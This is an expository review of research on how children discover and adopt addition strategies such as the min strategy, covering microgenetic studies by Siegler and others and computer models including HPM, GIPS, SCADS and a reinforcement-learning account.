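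Before Alibali, Stone and colleagues had also failed to find that mismatches predict learning. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow replied that Stone and colleagues would have found the effect if they had assessed mismatches differently. That may be right, but when an effect depends so much on how researchers assess mismatches, it is persuasive only if they set the assessment rules before they know which children learned. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* still treats children who produce mismatches as ready to learn. Given the conflicting results, it is safer to treat a mismatch as a sign that a child may be considering another strategy, which the child may never adopt.

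Unconscious use of the shortcut predicted what happened next much better, at least in the group that practiced only inversion problems, where most children reported the strategy within five trials. Even there, we learn more from the experiment about when children would report the shortcut than about which children would, because almost all of them eventually did. To find out whether gestures can be as informative, researchers would have to code them on every trial for several weeks and count the strategies that children gestured but never used as well as those they later adopted.

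## Tracking how a new strategy spreads after its first use

A child who has just discovered the min strategy may go back to counting from one on the next problem. In Siegler and Jenkins's study, use of the new strategy grew slowly. Siegler reports that just before the challenge problems were introduced in week eight, children used it on 15% of the trials on which they counted. Three of the eight children had probably not discovered it by then. If all eight counted about equally often, the other five used it on about 24% of their counting trials and longer methods on the rest.

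### What to record after the discovery trial

The simplest measure of uptake is the share of trials on which the child uses the new strategy, but it depends on which trials the researcher includes. For example, a child might at first recall 20 of every 100 answers and count to find the other 80, using the min strategy for 20 of them. Months later, the child might recall 70 answers and count to find the other 30, using the min strategy for 18. The strategy's share of all trials would fall from 20% to 18%, while its share of counting trials would rise from 25% to 60%. The share of counting trials is the better measure for studying how one way of counting replaces another.

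Researchers also need to know which problems the child uses it on, because the min strategy helps much more with some sums than with others. Young children are slower at counting when they start from a number other than one. If each of these counts takes *r* times as long as an ordinary count, the min strategy is quicker than the shortcut sum on *m* + *n* only when

*r* < (*m* + *n*) / (the smaller of *m* and *n*).

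| Sum | Counts with the shortcut sum | Counts with the min strategy | Min strategy is quicker if *r* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 + 23 | 25 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 9 + 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 7 + 4 | 11 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 + 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

According to Siegler, kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy considerably more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. A child who goes back to counting from one on 5 + 5 may be making a sensible choice.

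Variation in a child's strategies is more informative when the problem stays the same, because differences between problems can't explain it. *The role of intraindividual variability in learning and cognitive development* (2014) gives the example of a first grader who solves a sum by counting out both numbers on her fingers and, a few minutes later, solves the same sum by counting up from the larger number.

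A child can go a session without using a new strategy by chance, so its absence doesn't always indicate a relapse. A child who uses the min strategy on 15% of counting trials, and solves five problems per session by counting, will not use it at all in 44% of sessions. A relapse is much clearer when a child ends one session using the new strategy almost every time and starts the next without it, as many second graders did with the shortcut for inversion problems.

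Tests of transfer should include problems on which the new strategy fails. Counting up from the larger number works for every sum, so a test with only sums can't distinguish a child who understands the strategy from one who always says the larger number and counts upward. On 9 − 2, the second child would say "eleven". Children can also fail to transfer something useful. Science News describes infants who gradually learned to make safer choices on ramps while crawling, but headed straight down steep slopes again once they began to walk.

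### What the challenge problems changed

Within two sessions of the first challenge problems, such as 2 + 23, the min strategy's share of counting trials rose from 15% to 65%. Jones and VanLehn say these problems increased use of the strategy only among children who had already discovered it.

The size of the jump supports the main part of that claim. At most two children discovered the strategy after the challenge problems arrived. Two children out of eight could have added no more than 25 percentage points, even if they immediately used it whenever they counted. The other 25 points or more must have come from the five children who already knew it, whose own rate would have had to rise from about 24% to at least 64%. (This assumes again that all the children counted equally often. The percentages also come from the preliminary report, which had nine children.)

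Part of the increase was nearly automatic, since a child who counts at all on 2 + 23 almost has to start from the larger number. The children's choices on easier problems are better evidence that their preferences had changed. Siegler reports that the gains lasted after more standard problems, such as 7 + 4, replaced the challenge problems. But 7 + 4 also totals more than ten, so it is awkward to count out on fingers. The most convincing evidence would be lasting, greater use of the new strategy on sums like 2 + 3, which the children had been solving comfortably by counting from one.

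The study had no comparison group without challenge problems, but a fourfold increase within two sessions, after seven weeks of slow growth, is unlikely to be a coincidence. The most plausible explanation is that the challenge problems made the advantage of the min strategy obvious to children who could already use it.

### Did awareness help the strategy spread?

The children who seemed aware that they were adding in a new way reportedly went on to use the min strategy on about 60% of their counting trials, compared with less than 10% for the others.

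If the first figure describes the weeks before the challenge problems, it must be based on very few children. To produce the group's overall rate of 15%, the aware children would have had to account for between a tenth and a quarter of all counting trials, which suggests one or two children out of eight. If the figures also cover later weeks, they partly depend on when each child discovered the strategy. A child who discovered it just before week eight would have made most of their later attempts when everyone was using it more.

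A small group can still provide some evidence of an association between awareness of a strategy and its use. If three of the seven discoverers were aware of the strategy and were also its three heaviest users, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 35. If only one child were aware of it, the probability of that child being the heaviest user by chance would be 1 in 7.

Neither result would show that being aware of a strategy leads children to use it more. A child who often uses a strategy has more opportunities to notice it. Children who can easily count from five may also have more attention to spare for what they are doing and less reason to avoid the strategy.

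The coding could have exaggerated the difference too. If two children silently count on from the larger number, the coder will record the min strategy for the one who describes it and an older strategy for the one who says they counted from one. Comparing the children only on trials with audible counting would remove this bias.

A more direct way to test the effect of understanding a strategy is to explain it to some children. In *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children's Strategy Learning*, Crowley and Siegler considered three ways an explanation might help a child extend a new strategy. The child might remember its steps more accurately, choose it more often over other strategies, or keep better track of its goals. Their results supported the third possibility. Explanations helped children organize their goals in a new way, so they could keep using the new strategy despite interference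 from older ones.

The benefit varied with age, but it was the same whether children came up with the explanation themselves or heard it from the experimenter. This suggests that understanding what a strategy is for may matter more than noticing it without help. If so, a child who has started using the min strategy without realizing it might use it more after an adult explains it.

### Overlapping waves and the alternative of stages

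In Siegler's overlapping waves account, children use several strategies at any age. On a graph, each strategy has its own curve, which rises as children use the strategy more and falls as they come to prefer others. Psychologists had earlier described children as thinking in one way at each age, which would look like a staircase on a graph. For example, they described first and second graders as adding by counting up from the larger number, and children beyond third grade as recalling the answers.

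The research project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the theory's main claims. The right-hand column below adds a result that would count against each one.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- |
| People typically have several ways of thinking about the same thing | Most children use one strategy on nearly every trial |
| Development changes how often people use their existing strategies and also adds new ones | Old strategies disappear as soon as a better one arrives |
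| Children choose sensibly among strategies from early in learning, and improve with experience | New users of the min strategy choose it as often on 5 + 5 as on 9 + 1 |
| Children's understanding of a subject limits which new strategies they generate | Children often invent procedures that conflict with what they understand |

The last claim is the hardest to test. No child in Siegler and Jenkins's study tried a conceptually flawed way of adding, but nearly all the new strategies in Alibali, McNeil and Perrott's experiment on equations were wrong. The theory could still hold if those fourth graders did not understand the equal sign. To test that explanation, researchers would have to measure children's understanding before seeing which strategies they invent.

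Siegler's five dimensions of change describe the curves and can vary independently. In the addition study, the path ran from the shortcut sum to the min strategy, and the rate was slow for seven weeks and then fast. The breadth was the range of sums on which children used the new strategy. Variability includes both the mix of strategies each child used and the differences between children, such as how soon each one found the min strategy. The source is whatever produced the change, and the study provides better evidence about what increased the use of the min strategy than about what led children to discover it.

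A more flexible stage theory can also allow for a temporary mixture of strategies. Some theories that treat development as a dynamic system predict that behavior becomes variable during a transition and settles afterward. Microgenetic studies usually select children who are about to change, so they could consistently find mixtures even if most people used a single strategy most of the time.

### Do people mix strategies only while they are changing?

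Deanna Kuhn and three colleagues included adults in their ten-week study of reasoning partly to answer this question. According to *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition*, participants investigated what caused various outcomes and chose which cases to examine. Each week they had one session on a physical problem and one on a social problem. Examples in Science News include working out what affects a toy boat's speed and using school records to infer why students were failing.

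A good strategy for the boat problem is to compare two boats that differ only in, say, weight. If one is faster, weight makes a difference. A poor strategy is to see a light boat move quickly and conclude that its lightness made it fast, when it might also have had a different sail. The experimenters gave no instruction or feedback on how participants approached the problems.

Most individuals in both age groups used a mixture of valid and invalid strategies. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that variability is a general feature of human performance, not confined to developmental transitions. The finding is good evidence against the idea that mixtures occur only at a certain age, but weaker evidence against the more flexible stage theory, because the adults were also changing. A stronger test would be to look for mixtures in people whose performance had been steady for months.

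The researchers also measured breadth by replacing both problems with new ones at the start of the sixth week. Participants kept their progress, so they had learned more than how to deal with a particular boat. New strategies emerged at about the same time in the physical and social problems, although participants did worse on the social ones overall. A test of overall performance would have shown this gap but not the similar timing of the discoveries.

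Learning a better strategy doesn't automatically stop people from using a worse one. Kuhn and Pease (2010), in *The Dual Components of Developing Strategy Use*, distinguish strengthening a new strategy from inhibiting an old one. The two are hard to separate in addition, because a child who counts on from the larger number is not also counting from one on the same trial. Kuhn and Pease instead used software in which pupils examined cases and judged which of five features affected a risk, such as the risk of an avalanche. A pupil could draw a valid conclusion about one feature and an invalid one about another from the same case.

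Their analysis covered 34 fifth graders, who each took part in 8 to 15 sessions. By mid-December, after about seven weeks, most had largely mastered the first program but still did not use the best strategy every time. The researchers had excluded one pupil who used only ineffective strategies, which guaranteed some mixing in the sample, but a single exclusion can hardly explain the pattern.

### What makes young children change faster?

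In 1995 Siegler published a microgenetic study of number conservation, the understanding that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. All the children found out whether their answers were right. Siegler also asked some to explain their own answers and others to explain how he had known the correct one. The children who explained the correct answers learned the most. Because the groups differed in what they explained, the study gives better evidence about the source of change than an addition study in which every child receives the same practice. The children's progress was still typically gradual, and they used older ways of reasoning alongside newer ones.

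Chen and Siegler looked for the same pattern in toddlers. According to Science News, 42 children aged about one and a half and 44 aged about two and a half tried to get a toy from the middle of a table. They had six tools to choose from, but only a rake could both reach the toy and drag it in. Each child had five tries with one toy, five with a second toy and a different set of tools, and three with a third. After the third try with each of the first two toys, an experimenter showed some children how to use the correct tool, pointed to it for others, and gave the rest no help.

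Nearly all the toddlers used three or four strategies during the experiment, such as reaching with an arm, asking their mother for help, or batting at the toy with the wrong tool. The younger children did better after instruction, especially a demonstration, but often went back to their earlier methods. The older children changed much more completely. By the third toy, those who had received a demonstration or a hint usually chose the correct tool and rarely tried anything else.

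This is the clearest case in these studies of a new strategy taking over quickly, though the older toddlers had help from an adult. Some of them could also have still had other strategies that they didn't happen to use in their three tries on the last toy. A child who still used another method on one try in five would have about a 51% chance of not using it in three tries.

The number of strategies counted also depends on how researchers code behavior. A toddler might reasonably ask for help or play with the tools, but a researcher who counted only ways of physically reaching the toy would find less variety. Motivation also affected the results. Boys retrieved the toy more often than girls, but the difference disappeared in a follow-up study where the experimenter first encouraged all the children to use the tools. A child who rarely uses a strategy may therefore not know it, or may just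 not be very interested.

Older children can also change abruptly. In Alibali's research on equations, most children who received instruction improved unevenly over several trials. Sudden changes occurred mainly among children who began with only one or two strategies and were then taught a procedure. These children later scored much lower than the gradual learners on unfamiliar equations involving multiplication.

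Alibali suggests that gradual change may produce more flexible learning. But the difference could come from the lesson, since learning a procedure helped less with the multiplication problems than the other kinds of instruction did. A fairer test would compare abrupt and gradual learners who had the same lesson and started with the same number of strategies.

### Fitting the waves statistically

Most of this evidence comes from describing how often people use each strategy. In *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012), Van der Ven and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could reproduce the waves. They assessed 98 children learning single-digit multiplication, recording their strategies and accuracy once a week for eight weeks.

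They used a latent growth model, which estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each child. These describe a quantity that researchers can't observe directly, such as the maturity of the child's strategies. In a simple model of this kind,

maturity = starting level + rate × weeks.

As maturity increases, children become less likely to use an early strategy and more likely to use an advanced one. The following invented example has three strategies, with dividing lines at −2 and 2 on the maturity scale. The probabilities come from a standard S-shaped curve.

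| Maturity | Early strategy | Intermediate strategy | Advanced strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| −2 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 0 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| 2 | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

Although the child matures steadily, use of the intermediate strategy rises and then falls. Use of each strategy forms a wave without any sudden event in the child's development.

Van der Ven and colleagues report that their model confirmed Siegler's account. This is useful support because their sample was much larger than in most microgenetic studies. However, models like the one in the example produce waves in the fitted curves whenever maturity passes through the range of an intermediate strategy. To support Siegler's account, the model also has to predict individual children's choices better than a model in which each child jumps from one strategy to the next.

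The children's strategies and accuracy were strongly related, both in their starting levels and in how fast they changed. Working memory predicted both strategy and accuracy. The researchers interpret this as two separate effects, one on how mature a child's strategies are and another on how likely the child is to make a mistake in carrying them out. A child with poor working memory could therefore be slow to adopt a better strategy even after discovering it.

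Eight weeks is also a small part of the time children spend learning arithmetic. *Children's arithmetic strategy use and strategy change from Grade 3 to Grade 4* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how strategy use changes over longer periods in elementary school. It analyzes data from 1,947 pupils on larger addition and subtraction problems, such as 701 − 698, which a child can solve in only three steps by counting up from 698.

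## Explaining discovery with computer models

To simulate discovery on a computer, a researcher gives a program the count-all strategy and some way of learning, has it practice sums like the ones children solved, and checks whether the min strategy appears. The simulation has to produce the new strategy itself, whereas a statistical model can describe how a strategy's use rises and falls without explaining where the strategy came from.

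To match the records of children's addition, such a program should meet four requirements. It should find the min strategy while count-all still works. It should pass through the shortcut sum rather than strategies that children hardly ever use. It should rarely or never use an illegitimate strategy, meaning one that gives wrong answers even when carried out without slips, such as counting the first number twice. It should adopt the new strategy slowly and keep using older ones alongside it. The first and third requirements are hard to satisfy together because a program that is free to change a working procedure can easily break it.

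### HPM: removing steps that nothing uses

In *HPM* (Heuristic Procedure Modification), Neches (1981) described a program that improves a procedure by examining a record of its own work. The record lists the program's actions both chronologically and by the goals they served. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, search this record for patterns and build new instructions that replace or bypass old ones.

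One heuristic, which Jones and VanLehn quote from a later account by Neches, removes any step whose result no other step uses before the procedure ends. Suppose the program is solving 2 + 5 and has already learned to start the final count at "two", the number given in the problem, and continue over the other five fingers. No step now uses the two fingers it counted out at the beginning, so the program stops counting them out. Neches showed that this heuristic and two others were enough to turn count-all into the min strategy.

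HPM therefore doesn't require an impasse. The heuristic is also fairly safe, since it removes only steps that nothing else depends on. But deleting steps can't explain why a child starts comparing the two numbers, so the other heuristics have to account for that.

HPM accounts less well for the order in which children discover strategies. It has to go through two intermediate strategies to reach the min strategy. One is counting on from the first number, which coders in Siegler and Jenkins's study saw only rarely, and never before a child had discovered the min strategy. The coders never saw a child use the other. If HPM is right, all seven children who discovered the min strategy first used both intermediate strategies without being observed.

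HPM also keeps a complete record of its work indefinitely. Neches asked how people could have such detailed information when they can report so little of it. Children may remember more than they can describe, but a five-year-old seems unlikely to store every step of every sum.

### GIPS: learning when to stop counting

Jones and VanLehn wanted a program that used less memory and produced only the intermediate strategies seen in children. Their General Inductive Problem Solver (GIPS) has 16 operators for addition, each of which does one small thing, such as raising a finger or ending the count on one hand. GIPS learns when to choose each operator and when it can carry the operator out. After each problem, it adjusts what it has learned and can then discard its record of the steps it took.

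Both kinds of decision use the same formula:

odds = prior odds × (sufficiency of each feature that is present) × (necessity of each feature that is absent).

A feature is a fact about the situation, such as two fingers being up. Its presence raises the odds that the operator will work if its sufficiency is above 1, and its absence lowers those odds if its necessity is below 1. GIPS chooses the operator with the highest value, then uses a separate set of values to decide whether to carry it out immediately. If the result is above 1, GIPS tries to carry out the operator. Otherwise, it checks the operator's list of required conditions and works on any that are not yet met.

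Here is an invented example with only two features. GIPS has raised two fingers for the 2 in 2 + 5 but has not yet said "two". The prior odds of being able to end the count are 0.5. The fingers match the number, which has a sufficiency of 4. The spoken count does not match, and this feature has a necessity of 0.4. The odds are 0.5 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.8, so GIPS keeps counting. If later successes raise the sufficiency of the fingers to 6, the odds become 1.2, and GIPS tries to stop early.

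Most strategy changes come from changes in the conditions for ending a count. The following table shows these conditions for the left hand. At every stage, GIPS must also be raising and counting fingers on the left hand, and must have assigned that hand a number.

| Stage | Must the count match the number? | Must the raised fingers match the number? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count-all, at first | Yes | No |
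| Count-all, after practice | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut sum | No | Yes |
| Counting on | No | No |

To solve 2 + 5, GIPS might first assign 2 to the left hand and 5 to the right. It counts "one, two" on the left, resets the count to zero, and counts "one" to "five" on the right. Resetting the count also marks the hand as uncounted, so GIPS has to count all seven fingers again before it can answer.

With practice, GIPS learns that the number of raised fingers always matches the count when it finishes a hand. It adds this to the conditions for finishing a hand, but its visible behavior doesn't change. Eventually it tries ending the left hand's count when two fingers are up but the count is still at one. This works, so GIPS drops the requirement that the count match the number. It then uses the shortcut sum strategy, continuing from "two" to "seven" on the right hand instead of resetting the count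 between hands.

The spoken numbers no longer match the fingers on the right hand. Jones and VanLehn simulated the confusion this might cause by making GIPS fail on some trials when the larger number was on the right. GIPS learned from these failures to put the larger number on the left.

Finally, GIPS tries ending the left hand's count before raising any fingers. This also works, so it drops the requirement about fingers. It now starts at "five" and counts "six, seven". It tries the same change on the right hand, but this fails. If GIPS drops the left-hand requirement before learning to put the larger number first, it counts on from the first number instead. This strategy is optional in GIPS but a necessary step in HPM.

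GIPS found these strategies without reaching an impasse, but Jones and VanLehn supplied some of what led to them. They created the errors from which it learned to reorder the numbers. The later finding that children are especially inaccurate with the shortcut sum makes such errors plausible, but it does not show that they lead children to reorder. Jones and VanLehn also programmed GIPS to count whenever it raised a finger, which lets the count of the second number double as the count of the total. They say GIPS could have learned this habit, but they built it in to save time.

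GIPS has no principles of addition to keep it from adopting an illegitimate strategy, so it relies entirely on feedback. Jones and VanLehn point out that the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study also received feedback. But the children heard whether they were right only after giving an answer, while GIPS's user tells it whether each attempt to carry out an operator has succeeded. If an attempt fails, GIPS can go back to meeting the operator's usual conditions. A child who learned this way would first have to give the wrong answer, so coders should see some illegitimate strategies.

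Children's slow uptake of a new strategy is also a problem for the model. Jones and VanLehn did not simulate it, because they would have had to add strategies that use memory. They expect the change to be gradual because GIPS makes decisions from values that shift with experience. However, GIPS drops a condition as soon as it succeeds without that condition, which seems likely to make the change fairly abrupt. Their account of the challenge problems is more convincing. On 2 + 23, the larger number causes errors in older counting strategies but not in the min strategy, so GIPS would come to prefer the min strategy.

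In a 1994 journal article on GIPS, Jones and VanLehn again claimed success on both intermediate strategies and discovery without impasses. GIPS meets these two requirements better than HPM, but it does not explain why children seem to avoid bad strategies without trying them first.

### SCADS: proposing changes and rejecting bad ones

Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) argued in *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms* that two kinds of process have to work together. Associative processes strengthen whatever has worked before. Metacognitive processes use knowledge about one's own thinking, such as an understanding of what a strategy is supposed to achieve. The researchers argued that neither kind alone could explain why children's strategies vary so much yet stay within sensible limits.

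SCADS, the program that Shrager and Siegler published the following year, combines the two. Its associative part comes from an earlier program by Siegler and Shipley, which records how fast and how accurate each strategy has been on all problems, on problems with particular features, and on each individual problem. The stronger a strategy's record relative to the others, the more likely the earlier program is to choose it. That program also gradually recalls more answers and counts less. It can improve its choices but cannot discover a new strategy. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving*, a 2026 article, also simulates how counting and recall develop together and deals with choosing between them.

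Siegler explains that SCADS discovers strategies by using two heuristics to examine the steps it used on the previous problem. At first, carrying out count-all takes up most of the program's attention, but as counting becomes automatic, more attention is available for the heuristics.

On 2 + 5, those steps are counting to two, counting to five, and counting to seven. The first heuristic looks for redundant steps and deletes one set. SCADS might then propose the shortcut sum, but it might also propose counting the first number twice, which would give four.

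A component called the goal sketch filter checks each proposed strategy before SCADS tries it. The strategy must represent both numbers and include both in the total. The shortcut sum passes. Counting the first number twice fails because it leaves out the second, so SCADS discards it.

The second heuristic looks for an order that works better. If a strategy has been more successful when it starts with the larger number, SCADS proposes a version that always does so. On 2 + 5, this version starts with the five.

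*SCADS* lists eight similarities between the program and children. The program discovers the same strategies in the same order, without trial and error or failing first. It also applies a new strategy narrowly until challenging problems lead it to use the strategy more widely. SCADS therefore comes closer than GIPS to meeting all four requirements. Its weakest point is that, as Hansen and colleagues observe, it changes strategies much faster than the children did.

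Another objection is that SCADS has the filter from the start. A child would need to know quite a lot about addition to recognize that every strategy must include each number exactly once. SCADS doesn't explain how a child who is still learning to add would come to know this.

### SCADS*: interrupting one strategy with another

Siegler and Araya extended SCADS to inversion problems and called the new version SCADS*. It starts with procedures for adding and subtracting, and with the rule that any number minus itself is zero. Given 18 + 16 − 16, it processes the numbers from left to right.

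With practice, SCADS* has enough spare attention to reconsider its strategy partway through a problem. It usually first does this near the end of a problem, because more attention becomes available as a calculation proceeds. On 18 + 16 − 16, for example, the program adds 18 and 16, processes the last number, detects that the two 16s cancel, and answers 18, which an observer would code as negation.

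Processing the right-hand side of one problem makes SCADS* more likely to use the information there on the next. This effect, called priming, gradually spreads from the last number to the middle one, and the program interrupts its calculation earlier. It may start adding 18 and 16 but answer before it finishes. Eventually it compares the two 16s before calculating anything.

Siegler and Stern's coding scheme had five strategies, but SCADS* contains only two, computation and the shortcut. The other three codes describe a shortcut that interrupts computation at some point or one that the program can't yet report. A behavior that researchers code as a separate strategy may therefore be a switch between two familiar ones.

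SCADS* also has to learn when the shortcut applies. It records features of each problem, including irrelevant ones such as the color of the type. It then compares how often a strategy does unusually well when a feature is present and when it is absent. If the difference stays large for several trials, the feature starts to influence the choice of strategy. The program thus learns to use the shortcut when the second and third numbers match.

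Whether SCADS* can report a strategy depends on a quantity called verbalization activation:

verbalization activation = number of uses × average time per use.

The SCADS* program can report a strategy once the total time it has spent using that strategy passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10 seconds, SCADS* can report computation after one use, which takes 12 seconds. The shortcut takes 2.7 seconds, so the total is 8.1 seconds after three uses and 10.8 after four. SCADS* would therefore use the shortcut three times before being able to report it.

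This rule fits the inversion data but is hard to reconcile with the addition study. Children took unusually long on their first min trial, so the rule suggests that they should have been able to report the new strategy almost immediately. Yet some continued to say they had counted from one. Either the threshold must be higher for addition, or something other than time and practice must affect what children can report.

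Between sessions, SCADS* loses part of its record of how effective each strategy has been. Strong strategies lose some of their advantage, so the program often goes back to calculating at the start of the next session. But it keeps part of what it learned and recovers the shortcut more quickly than it first found it.

Siegler and Araya ran the program 50 times, varying its settings to represent children with different abilities. The table compares these runs with Siegler and Stern's results.

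| Measure | Children | SCADS* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the shortcut and could report it | Almost all | 100% |
| Used the unconscious shortcut | Almost all | 81% |
| Reported the shortcut without first using it unconsciously | A little over 10% | 30% |
| Unconscious shortcut on the three trials before the first reported one | 80% | 60% |
| Unconscious shortcut over the whole experiment | 9% | 7% |

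(The children's figure for the three trials before the first report comes from the group that practiced only inversion problems.)

The program reproduces the main pattern, in which unconscious use of the shortcut is rare overall but common just before the first report of it, but it goes through an unconscious phase somewhat less often than children do. It also reproduces the benefits of practicing only inversion problems and the resulting tendency to apply the shortcut where it doesn't work.

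Siegler and Araya already knew the nine main findings they wanted SCADS* to reproduce, and they added several mechanisms to reproduce them. The 50 runs show that these mechanisms are sufficient to produce behavior much like the children's, but not that children use the same mechanisms. Showing that they do would require the program to predict something researchers had not yet observed, such as how long children would take to report another fast strategy.

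### Biased exploration: discovery without a filter

Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland tried to explain the discovery of the min strategy without the filter. Their program learns by reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. Such a program normally has to try many bad actions before it finds good ones. Hansen and colleagues reduced this problem by biasing theirs toward what children can already do before they learn to add.

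A child has three relevant counting skills: reciting the number words in order, counting a set of objects to find out how many there are, and handing over a requested number of objects. The count-all strategy combines the last two. The child produces a set of objects for each number and then counts all the objects together.

When it can't recall the answer, the program has five possible actions:

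- produce a set for the first number
- produce a set for the second number
- count all the raised fingers
- raise one more finger and say the next number
- give the last number it said as the answer

The program keeps track of how many fingers are up and which number it said last. Hansen and colleagues used only sums with totals up to five, so the example here is 2 + 3 instead of 2 + 5. There are ten such problems. For each one, the program stores a separate preference for each of five actions in each of 36 combinations of fingers and number words, which makes 1,800 preferences.

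The program has two parts. One, the actor, turns preferences into probabilities and selects an action. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. After each action, the program calculates

error = reward + expected future reward now − expected future reward before the action.

If the error is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the program becomes more likely to choose it again. Rewards that arrive sooner count for more, so the program gradually favors faster methods. Each adjustment changes the existing procedure only slightly, which keeps the program from abandoning count-all for something worse.

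On 2 + 3, the program usually uses count-all, but it also has a weak tendency to continue any count it has started. Sometimes, after counting to two, it raises another finger for "three" and continues to five. This gives the right answer sooner than usual, so the program becomes more likely to do the same thing next time. This strategy is the shortcut sum, which the program finds without looking for redundant steps.

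The program also has to stop at the right point. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a child stops when the number feels right, since recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. In the program, count-all on 2 + 3 already ends with five fingers up and "five" as the last word, so the preference for answering at that point exists before the program tries the shortcut. This makes the discovery easier than it would be for a child solving an unfamiliar sum such as 2 + 23, because the child can hardly recognize the answer without having met it before.

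The program reaches the min strategy after it begins to recall parts of a problem. Once it has produced three fingers many times, it can put up all three at once without counting and then continue "four, five". Starting with three takes one step fewer than starting with two, so the program learns to begin with the larger number.

In this account, the program assembles a strategy while solving a problem rather than choosing a whole one at the start. Hansen and colleagues had to examine the program's sequence of actions on each trial to decide which strategy it had used. Some sequences did not match any strategy researchers had reported in children. In the most common of these, "retrieve larger, then sum", the program put up fingers for the larger number all at once, counted out the smaller number, and then counted all the fingers from one.

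The program used this pattern on 13% of trials. The pattern helped it learn to start with the larger number before it could count on, so it did not need to go through a stage of counting on from the first number, as HPM did. Hansen and colleagues think researchers might have coded this pattern in children as count-all, which also involves putting up fingers for both numbers and counting them together, and they combined the two when comparing the program with the children.

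That explanation is possible but needs checking. Researchers could look at videos from other studies to see whether, on a problem like 2 + 3, children put up three fingers together before counting out the other two. If the program is accurate, this should happen in about 13 of every 100 trials. If children almost never do it, the program no longer explains how they learn to start from the larger number.

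On average over 100 runs, the program changed strategies more gradually than SCADS and found the min strategy at about the same time as the children. It made errors on 13.4% of trials, compared with 15% in Siegler and Jenkins's study, but the program had easier problems, since the children also solved sums with larger totals.

Most of the errors that Hansen and colleagues classified came from recalling a wrong answer, and most of the others came from counting past the right one. They found no cases of counting one number twice. But they classified only the most common sequences, which covered just over half of the errors. The rest could make up more than 6% of all trials, and some might involve illegitimate strategies.

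If the program tried illegitimate strategies even occasionally, it would not match children's behavior. Siegler and Jenkins's study had at least 1,120 trials and no known illegitimate strategies. If children had an independent 1% chance of using one on each trial, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 50,000. Coders could have missed some when a child counted silently, but the program would still need to keep such attempts very rare.

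### Learning from a teacher's example

*A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development* presents another recent model that does not use the filter. In this model, children first try to reproduce what a teacher did and only later try to solve problems quickly or accurately. The model builds possible strategies from simple operations such as counting and comparing, and gives each one a probability that depends on how simple it is and how well it performs.

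In a talk on the model, Giles and colleagues explain why they included the teacher. Without one, the model starts by counting on from the first number, because this is the simplest procedure. It then moves to the min strategy and never uses count-all or the shortcut sum. If the model must first match a teacher who uses count-all, it starts with count-all. When it begins practicing alone, it moves to the shortcut sum, which is faster but still fits the teacher's example fairly well. It later moves to counting on from the first number and finally to the min strategy.

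The model becomes less likely to use illegitimate strategies because they give wrong answers, so it requires the right answers but not the principles of addition. It produces the same order of strategies whether it favors speed or accuracy, because fewer counts take less time and leave fewer chances for error.

With its teacher, this model explains better than the others why children begin with a slow strategy, since the others all just start with count-all. But like HPM, it has the problem of predicting a stage of counting on from the first number. Giles and colleagues treat that stage as part of the sequence shown by Siegler and Jenkins's study, but coders saw no child go through it on the way to the min strategy.

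### Do children know what makes a strategy legitimate?

Siegler and Crowley (1994), in *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, provide the most direct evidence that children have the knowledge in SCADS's filter. They asked five-year-olds who did not yet use the min strategy to judge how smart different strategies were. The children rated the min strategy above an equally unfamiliar illegitimate strategy, and as highly as their own strategy of counting from one.

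In a second experiment, nine-year-olds judged strategies for tic-tac-toe. They did not yet use forking, in which a player creates two ways to win at once, but they rated it above their own approach of completing a winning line or blocking the opponent's. So children can sometimes recognize a good strategy before they use it, in games as well as in arithmetic.

But recognizing a strategy that an adult demonstrates is different from rejecting a bad idea of one's own. The five-year-olds might have had the knowledge without using it during discovery. They could also have judged the strategies by something simpler, such as whether the answer seemed right.

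Hansen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The critic in their program already estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, so it could also assign a value to a strategy that the program has only observed. The value would be high if the strategy led to a familiar, successful state. Hansen and colleagues have not tested this extension. The current program stores separate values for each problem, so it would have little basis for evaluating a strategy on a sum it had never practiced.

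Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006) challenged the evidence for Siegler's account in *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*. The account predicts that children who understand the goals of addition will recognize counting on as correct even if they don't use it. They interviewed 20 kindergartners about the procedures they used and asked them to evaluate correct and incorrect ones. The results did not support the prediction.

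If these children were typical, the filter would have a serious flaw, because a child who does not recognize counting on as legitimate would reject it as soon as it came to mind and never discover it. Baroody and colleagues instead argue that children need a major conceptual advance before they can evaluate or learn such a procedure.

The two studies only partly conflict. A child can think one unfamiliar strategy is smarter than another without being sure it is correct. Judging the counting-on strategy may also require understanding that "five" can stand for five counted objects, which isn't needed to notice that a strategy ignores one of the numbers. The later study included only 20 children, so it can't rule out that some children have the knowledge SCADS requires. Together, the results suggest that young children can reject some bad strategies but may not recognize every good one.

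Giles and colleagues raise two broader objections to metacognitive explanations. The first is that there is no evidence that children revise their strategies metacognitively, since children often have little insight into how they add. But Siegler and Crowley's results are at least indirect evidence, and a child might reject a bad idea without being able to explain why. The second objection is that such models don't explain why practice leads to new strategies. SCADS does explain this, because in the model practice makes the old strategy automatic and leaves more attention for finding a new one.

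### An experiment to decide between the accounts

Researchers could learn more by watching children who aren't told whether their answers are right. GIPS and the biased exploration program both depend on feedback to eliminate bad strategies. Without feedback, nothing stops a learner that prefers speed from using a quick procedure that gives the wrong answer. SCADS's filter should work equally well with or without feedback.

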